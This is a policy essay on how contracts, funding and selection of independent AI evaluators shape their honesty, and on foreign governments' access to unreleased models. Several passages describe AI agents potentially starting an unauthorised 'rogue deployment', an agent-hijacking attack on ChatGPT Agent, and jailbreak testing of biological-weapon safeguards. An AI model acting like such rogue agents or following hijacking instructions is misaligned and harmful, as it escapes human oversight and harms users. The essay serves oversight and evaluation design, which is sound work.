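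An evaluator has to see what the developer removed to judge a redaction. Otherwise, it can only say that something is missing. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. A contract should require the developer to provide both versions whenever an evaluator reviews the developer's own document.

Public criticism may restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't undo a redaction. If METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic disagrees, readers cannot tell who is right. METR's terms would be better if they let a third party whom both sides trust read the disputed passage and rule on it. The third party would need to see only a few paragraphs, so the added security risk would be small.

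### Setting deadlines

A developer that cannot veto a report may still be able to delay it until few people care. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. Its two reviews of sections of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's list. These dates do not show who was responsible for the delays, and careful reviewing is slow. But the top models change every few weeks, so even a good-faith delay can mean that the developer has replaced the model by the time the review comes out.

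One possible timetable gives each side a limit:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the draft to the developer |
| 7 | The developer's last day to send corrections and redaction requests, each with its category |
| 10 | The evaluator accepts or disputes each request |
| 20 | The third person rules on disputed passages |
| 21 | The evaluator publishes, leaving blank any passage still in dispute |

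If the developer misses its deadline, the evaluator publishes the draft, removing only what is clearly dangerous. The evaluator also needs a deadline for its draft, or it could leave a damaging accusation unresolved for months.

Three weeks is too long if a model is about to go on sale or is already causing harm. The contract should let the evaluator take an urgent finding straight to the people who decide on the release, and require those people to answer in writing before they go ahead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The company can still disagree with a finding, but its written answer creates a record that outsiders can later ask to see.

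### METR's trial with four companies

The best-documented test of such rules is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot to assess the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. METR concluded that those agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

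Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report covering all four. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft as notice and made clear that it was not asking for approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

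So the companies could keep evidence out of the report but could not block its publication. This improved on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR could always have published conclusions based on public information and its own tests of public models. But a company could still keep the most worrying fact out of the report if that fact was in its private files.

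METR mentioned redactions explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It calls this a subjective judgement, and says that companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims that the report doesn't explicitly note. Its summary statement says that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A count of redactions for each company would have helped readers judge how much to rely on that statement.

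METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

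Most careful writers would drop a weak and marginal accusation, so that choice alone is not alarming. The reluctance to compare companies harmed readers more, since customers and governments may need to know which developer is the most careless. A single leader would have no peers to be compared with, but METR would depend even more on its relationship with that developer. A rule that every redaction must appear in a public count would help, because the evaluator could not waive it to protect the relationship.

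### Leaving an evaluation

METR also let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved non-public information for the report. METR says it offered this option because it relies on good relationships. The option let a company that feared embarrassment join without much risk, but it also weakens the evidence readers get from the reports that do appear.

Suppose evaluators begin 100 reviews and 20 of them turn up a serious problem. Companies withdraw silently from 15 of those 20, and from 5 of the other 80 for ordinary reasons such as a cancelled product. Readers then see 80 reports, of which 5, or about 6%, describe a serious problem, although 20% of the reviews found one.

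Now suppose evaluators publish the start date of every review. Readers can see that 20 reviews never led to a report. They do not know which 15 of those found a serious problem, but they have good reason to ask each company why it left. A company that expects the question has less to gain by leaving.

A reasonable compromise is to let a company withdraw silently until it hands over its first confidential document. After that, the evaluator would announce any withdrawal and say how far the work had got, without revealing secrets. The evaluator also needs the right to leave and explain why, for example if the developer cuts off promised access. With a single leader, a silent exit would be even more serious than in METR's pilot, where three companies would have remained.

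### Private interviews with staff

Employees often know about problems that no document records. The private interviews METR requests would let them speak without a manager in the room. A developer mainly worries that employees may reveal something unrelated to safety or repeat gossip as fact.

At OpenAI, Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with staff on an approved list. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The restriction protects secrets, and it probably saves time if the listed staff know the answers. But an employee cannot report a problem through Apollo without alerting management. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the programme, told NPR that staff help outside researchers find their blind spots.

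OpenAI has a second control over what staff say. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records fell outside its agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI could decline, and Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

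Attestation is a sensible protection against hearsay, and Apollo's right to report a refusal makes it harder to abuse. But it still depends on the company confirming evidence against itself. It could also expose the source, since perhaps only three people knew about the monitor.

A better clause would accept a statement from two employees who did not rely on each other, or from one employee plus a document, instead of attestation. It would let any employee contact the evaluator through a channel the company does not monitor. The evaluator would keep names to itself and combine or delay details that could identify someone. The company could still exclude a few subjects, as Anthropic does with model architecture. This protects secrets with less damage than excluding people, because an employee who may not discuss architecture can still report that a manager ignored an alarm.

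### Protecting staff who talk to evaluators

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators spent only six days on site, over three visits. They must have relied heavily on contacts like him.

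Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. These accounts come from the researchers' own posts, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces in part. In a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

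OpenAI disputes this. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered. They said the firings were not about raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not say what information the three had mishandled.

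Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what the two sides have published. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an evaluator. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, but on narrower terms than METR wanted.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Someone who has read that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR will probably be more careful about answering METR's next question. A contract can reduce that fear if it:

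- lists in writing what staff may share with the evaluator, and treats anything on the list as authorised
- names a person who can clear doubtful material within a day, so that employees have a record of permission
- requires written reasons before the company punishes anyone over contact with an evaluator
- lets an outside reviewer read the evidence and decide whether the contact was within the rules

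These terms would not protect somebody who sold model weights to a competitor. They would also help a company that had acted properly, because the reviewer could confirm, without publishing the secret involved, that an employee had broken a rule. An employee not party to the contract might be unable to enforce it, so the employment agreement should include the same protection.

### Signs that a clause is failing

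Evaluators can make failures easier to spot by publishing with every report the number of redactions requested and accepted, interviews requested and refused, attestations declined, and days spent on each step. Most of the signs below could also have an innocent cause.

| Clause | Sign of failure | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or notice | Every published report is favourable, and some reviews never appear | The evaluator ran out of money or staff |
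| Redaction | The conclusions survive but most of the examples behind them are gone | The examples would help attackers |
| Disclosure of redactions | The evaluator stops saying whether redactions mattered | There were none |
| Deadlines | Reports regularly appear after the next model has replaced the one they describe | The evaluator found a fault late and had to repeat its tests |
| Staff interviews | Everyone interviewed came from the company's first list | The list included all the relevant people |
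| Staff protection | Unprompted contacts from employees fall to almost nothing after a dismissal | The company has fixed the problems they were reporting |
| Withdrawal | A company that took part in one round is missing from the next | The evaluator changed the subject of the review |

METR tentatively plans another exercise for late 2026, similar to its four-company pilot, which would let readers check the last of these. If a company is missing, METR should at least say whether it invited that company.

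An evaluator that sees one of these signs needs ways to respond short of leaving, because a threat to leave is hard to believe when there is only one leader to evaluate. It could first describe the problem in the report's section on limitations. If the problem continued, it could refuse to give an overall conclusion, much as a financial auditor can decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts. The contract should bar the developer from citing such a report as evidence that its model is safe.

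## Choosing and paying the evaluators

An evaluator that declines to give an overall conclusion takes a financial risk if the developer decides whether to hire it again. In many industries, the company under audit picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to keep it, so the auditor's income depends on a client that would usually prefer a favorable report. Some evaluators will report honestly anyway, but if developers are free to choose, lenient evaluators will tend to keep more clients and grow faster.

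### What a harsh report costs

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a mild report, but a 50% chance after a harsh one. The evaluator can expect $900,000 next year after a mild report and $500,000 after a harsh one, so a harsh report costs it $400,000. The loss is larger if the contract can be renewed every year. An evaluator that always writes mild reports can expect $9 million in future fees. One harsh report now, followed by mild ones, reduces that to $5 million.

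An evaluator that loses a client may find another. If *F* is the fee, *p* and *q* are the chances of renewal after a mild and a harsh report, and *r* is the chance of replacing a lost client at the same fee, the cost of harshness next year is

*F* × (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *r*)

With several developers at the frontier, *r* might be 75%, and a harsh evaluation would cost the evaluator only $100,000. With a single leader, no other client needs the same work, so *r* is close to zero and the cost returns to nearly $400,000.

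Under random assignment, an evaluator's past reports don't affect its chance of being hired again. If an outside body draws one of four qualified evaluators each year, each has a 25% chance of getting the job. Embedded evaluators need months to learn a company's systems, so yearly draws would be wasteful for them. A better version would draw one evaluator for a three-year term with no renewal.

The developer can still reward leniency in other ways. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators may own shares in the company or later take a job there. Anthropic accepts part of this concern and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

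### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested the effect of changing these incentives. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factory hired and paid. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

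Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 473 factories. For two years, a randomly selected half of them followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000.
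- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of factories complied, while re-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

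The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up their waste water. Capping a few very high readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those had the most reason to improve.

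Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

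### What carries over to AI

The same auditors behaved differently under different rules, so hiring an evaluator with an excellent reputation does not solve the problem if the leading developer also controls whether the contract is renewed. The old Gujarat rules also show that rotation is not enough when the company chooses the next auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating AI evaluators after a set period, which will work much better if someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

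A second evaluator could also check the first one's work by repeating a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint, without telling the first evaluator which ones. The contract would have to require the developer to keep the checkpoint and let the second evaluator use it.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same methods, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model might escape human control. A bonus for matching the second evaluator would reward two teams for missing the same problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a separate team could train a model with a hidden fault, and evaluators would earn the bonus by finding it.

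Three other differences limit the comparison:

- Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more than 30 audit firms, so a few bad assignments mattered little. With one leader, a single unlucky draw could put a weak evaluator in charge for the whole term.
- Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, whereas METR's team has desks at Anthropic. People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their view of what is reasonable, even if their pay does not depend on it. Re-checks are good at catching invented numbers but not at catching a softened judgement.
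- Gujarat's regulator acted on what it knew. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. A leading AI developer that invites evaluators voluntarily faces no comparable penalty, so more truthful reports might not change what it does.

### Donations and fees

METR is the main example of an evaluator funded by donations. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder had said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept up to half of its funding from individual employees of these companies, excluding senior decision-makers.

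Donors have become more generous. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

METR loses no fee if it writes a harsh report, but it does accept access to models and a large number of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. If these were worth $1 million a year to METR, and a developer were as likely to withdraw them as to end the contract in the example, a harsh report would again cost an expected $400,000. Donors could remove part of that pressure by paying for the tokens, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

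Donations can also make an evaluator seem less independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR could address some of these concerns by publishing the size of each large donation and asking another evaluator to review the assessments most open to doubt.

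Consultancies can grow faster than non-profit evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than any non-profit evaluator has. But Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, as in the example. Anthropic says the work was too urgent to wait for a better system and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture plans to work with other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

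On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. The second condition is a problem for any large consultancy that earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. The third condition is easy to write into a contract but hard to enforce, because a developer can reward mild reports without any written agreement by renewing contracts more often after them than after harsh ones.

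### Pools, levies and endowments

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

A pool works less well when one company contributes much more than the rest. If the leader pays $50 million and three smaller companies pay $10 million each, the leader supplies more than 60% of the budget and can threaten to leave. The fund could reduce that threat by collecting several years of contributions in advance.

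A levy would use a similar formula but make payment a legal duty, so the leader could not withdraw. Bank supervisors often fund themselves this way, by charging the banks they examine. The risk would then be that the government cuts the rate or redirects the money. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it.

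Wallsten's remedy is an endowment that the donor can never take back. He proposes an institute of about 14 resident scholars with a budget of roughly $12 million a year. It would study the incentives and institutions around AI, which doesn't require access to models, but an evaluator could be funded the same way. If an endowment spends 4% of its capital each year, Wallsten's institute would need $300 million. If the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years went into an endowment instead, it would give an evaluator $40 million a year indefinitely. The evaluator would get much less at first, but Anthropic could not end the funding after a harsh report. However, donors would also have no easy way to remove staff who became complacent.

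### Licensed verifiers and resident examiners

Governments can also decide who is fit to evaluate. In June 2025 the policy non-profit Fathom proposed independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in Congress in July 2026, and several states have begun to legislate on it. CNBC quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warning that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

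Licensing excludes incompetent evaluators and gives the rest a licence they could lose. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and they still competed to please the factories they audited. A licensing law should therefore also stop the developer from choosing its own verifier, at least for the reviews that outsiders rely on most.

Anthropic has compared METR to resident bank examiners, but those examiners are more independent, because the regulator chooses them and the bank cannot send them away. If the leading developer were a state-backed project, however, the state would be examining itself, which is a weakness that matters to other governments.

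| Model | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What a single leader could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Donors | Withdraw access and free tokens |
| Consultancy fees | The developer | The developer | End the contract after a harsh report |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily | Stop contributing |
| Levy | A public body or independent fund | Developers, by law | Lobby for a lower rate |
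| Endowed institute | The institute | Past donors | Refuse access |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Pick the most lenient name on the list |
| Resident examiners | The regulator | Taxpayers or the industry | Lobby the government, or hire the examiners away |

The best combination for a single leader would probably be a levy, a list of licensed evaluators, and random assignment from that list for a fixed term. Until a law provides for this, the leader could pay several years of fees into an independent fund and let the fund choose the evaluator. The leader would still control access, so its contract with the fund would have to promise the same access to whichever evaluator the fund picked.

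### What six people can cover

METR has six people inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

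A rough calculation supports part of his criticism. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, or 138 if reading, meetings and writing take half of that. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. At that pace, the team could do 46 such exercises a year, or about 34 if each needed another week to test the company's fixes.

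Thirty-four close examinations of a company provide substantial scrutiny, but they cover only a sample of its work. Financial auditors also rely on samples, which can be informative if the auditor chooses them and readers know what they left out. Each report should therefore list the training runs, safeguards and internal uses of AI that nobody examined. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. A contract could require this by setting a minimum team size that rises with each major model.

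Hiring evaluators may be harder than funding them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so placing six at each of five developers would take more than half of them, not counting anyone needed to re-check their work. METR's founder called hiring the central constraint on its work, made worse by the salaries AI companies offer. Some for-profit evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But people who are good at writing such tests may not be prepared to investigate a training run.

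Many of the people who already have that skill work for the developers. They may own shares that they cannot yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, and those who leave may hope to return. An evaluator could keep new recruits from assessing their former employer's models until they have sold their shares, and could require departing staff to wait a year before joining a company they assessed. Much longer waits would protect independence but would drive away recruits the field badly needs.

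### When one evaluator becomes dominant

METR published ten assessments of AI companies between March and early November 2026. Six covered Anthropic alone, three covered OpenAI, and one covered four companies. METR also advises the European AI Office and partners with UK AISI, one of its donors. If METR's methods have a blind spot, several companies and governments may share it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

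A developer cannot easily replace a dominant evaluator and so may accept stronger terms, which benefits the weaker parties. But the same position could allow the evaluator to demand favours for a good report. Duflo and colleagues note that a flat fee under Gujarat's new rules prevented auditors from charging factories to avoid a bad report. A flat fee would help here too. Random assignment also needs several credible candidates.

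Whoever funds evaluation can keep any one evaluator from dominating by reserving part of the work, perhaps the random fifth set aside for re-checking, for organisations that use different methods. New evaluators will find it easier to start if established ones share their tools, as METR does with Hawk, its open-source platform for testing AI agents. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. This will help only if developers cannot assign the difficult questions to the most lenient evaluator, so the fund should decide who examines what.

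## Giving other governments access to models that are not publicly released

Once a developer sells public access to a model, any government can buy an account and test it, at least with the safeguards on. A government needs permission to examine a model that is unreleased or on restricted release. If a single developer leads, that permission might come from the company or its home government, and a foreign government might have to persuade both.

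Other governments want access to an unreleased model so they can test what harm it could do to their networks and citizens. They also want to use it for defence, by searching the software in their hospitals and power stations for flaws before an attacker finds them. Testing takes a small expert team a few weeks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, while defence takes months of access for the many engineers who maintain the software. A country could get one kind of access without the other, and a good rule for allocating testing access may not suit defence.

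### How the home government controls access

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks early US government access to the most capable models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". By its terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

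Developers can also work with the US government to select the trusted partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that one purpose of this early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A foreign government that wants its water companies among them may therefore have to lobby Washington as well as the developer. It would also have trouble finding out what to argue. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it in September.

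The US government can also take access away. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring the company to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the letter did not give specific details of the national-security concern. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

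Anthropic was selling newer versions of both models by November. Even so, a foreign institute midway through a month-long test would have lost its access that evening, regardless of its contract with Anthropic. An agreement with the developer alone is therefore not enough. The developer's home government should sign it too, or grant named foreign testers a standing exemption that it can withdraw only after a notice period.

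A leading developer may not object to its government's role. OpenAI wrote in a paper on security for its foreign partnerships that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". In a later proposal for American law, it argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. If a leading developer took the same view, other governments would depend on the United States to run the tests and share the results.

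### What CAISI and UK AISI get from developers

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety.

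In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other parts of the US government can take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified facilities. Both announcements describe feedback to the developers, but neither includes a commitment to publish a report.

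OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes most fully what such testing can achieve. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that seemed harmless at first because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following malicious instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

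By contrast, UK AISI began in May 2025 to attack the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced bans and how it trained its filters. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

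CAISI confirms on a NIST page, in general terms, that its work with UK AISI led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the details come mostly from the companies. UK AISI's work is somewhat better evidence than a company's statement that it fixed a flaw, because the institute kept attacking the strengthened safeguards. But UK AISI had advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

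ChatGPT users in every country benefited from these fixes without their governments having to do anything. But a government outside the arrangement could not ask either institute to test the attack that worried it most.

Both institutes were in a weaker position by late 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 before release only a few months earlier, so a record of useful work does not guarantee access to later models.

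CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Some critics fear politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

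CAISI could use more money, since its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The United States spends much less on testing than Britain even though it, unlike Britain, could order the leading American companies to open their models.

A foreign government that relies on CAISI's results also has to consider the centre's mandate. As set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it includes representing US interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Suppose CAISI finds that an American model can disable a common type of power grid. Other countries would then have a good reason to regulate the model, which gives the centre a reason not to tell them. Its technical staff may well be honest, but other governments should not have to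 rely on their honesty alone.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest case of one company choosing whom to help. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and instead gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

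The 11 named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and JPMorganChase is the only bank. Capacity (2026) describes them as mainly large technology companies and security firms. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Meanwhile, Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

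In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first group had not covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. Anthropic did not publish a list of the new members. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the countries included Australia, Canada, France and Germany, and 9to5Mac, citing the same source, reports that Samsung and NATO joined.

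Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are sensible for defence, but they select organisations rather than states. The French government does not learn what an enemy could do with the model just because a French company can use it to repair its own products.

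Countries without a partner still benefited, because anyone can install the repaired versions of OpenBSD or Linux. A patch for free software is therefore close to a public good, even though the model itself is a club good. Patches help less with software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, since no partner has a reason to examine it. They also take time to arrive. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so everyone had roughly that long to prepare.

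A government that demands access to a model should also check whether it could use it. Anthropic found that verifying, disclosing and repairing software flaws had become slower than finding them. A health ministry with the model and three engineers would soon have a long list of flaws in its own systems, which it would have to keep from attackers. Such a ministry may benefit more from borrowed engineers than from access to the model.

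By October Anthropic had replaced the single programme with three tiers of vetted access and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. OpenAI also vets customers for GPT-6 Cyber, and it wants to widen access to defensive tools for "trusted actors across society", according to its cybersecurity plan. Neither programme is nearly large enough yet. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, which is at most one in a thousand of those. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually run such projects.

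### What the international network offers its members

Governments already cooperate on testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The later name reflects a narrower purpose: improving the science of evaluation. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

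The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups, as they completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators, meant to make different teams' results easier to compare. The guidance explains how to choose a test, how to get a model's best performance, and how to record and check the results.

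*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and assumes the evaluator uses tests someone else has written. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, so it does not cover work like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent or UK AISI's search for jailbreaks. A government with no testing team could use the document to start one, but that team would not yet be ready to examine a model like Mythos.

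Each member of the Network has to make its own agreement with each developer to test its models, because membership does not give it the right to do so. The companies turned away even the UK, which coordinates the Network.

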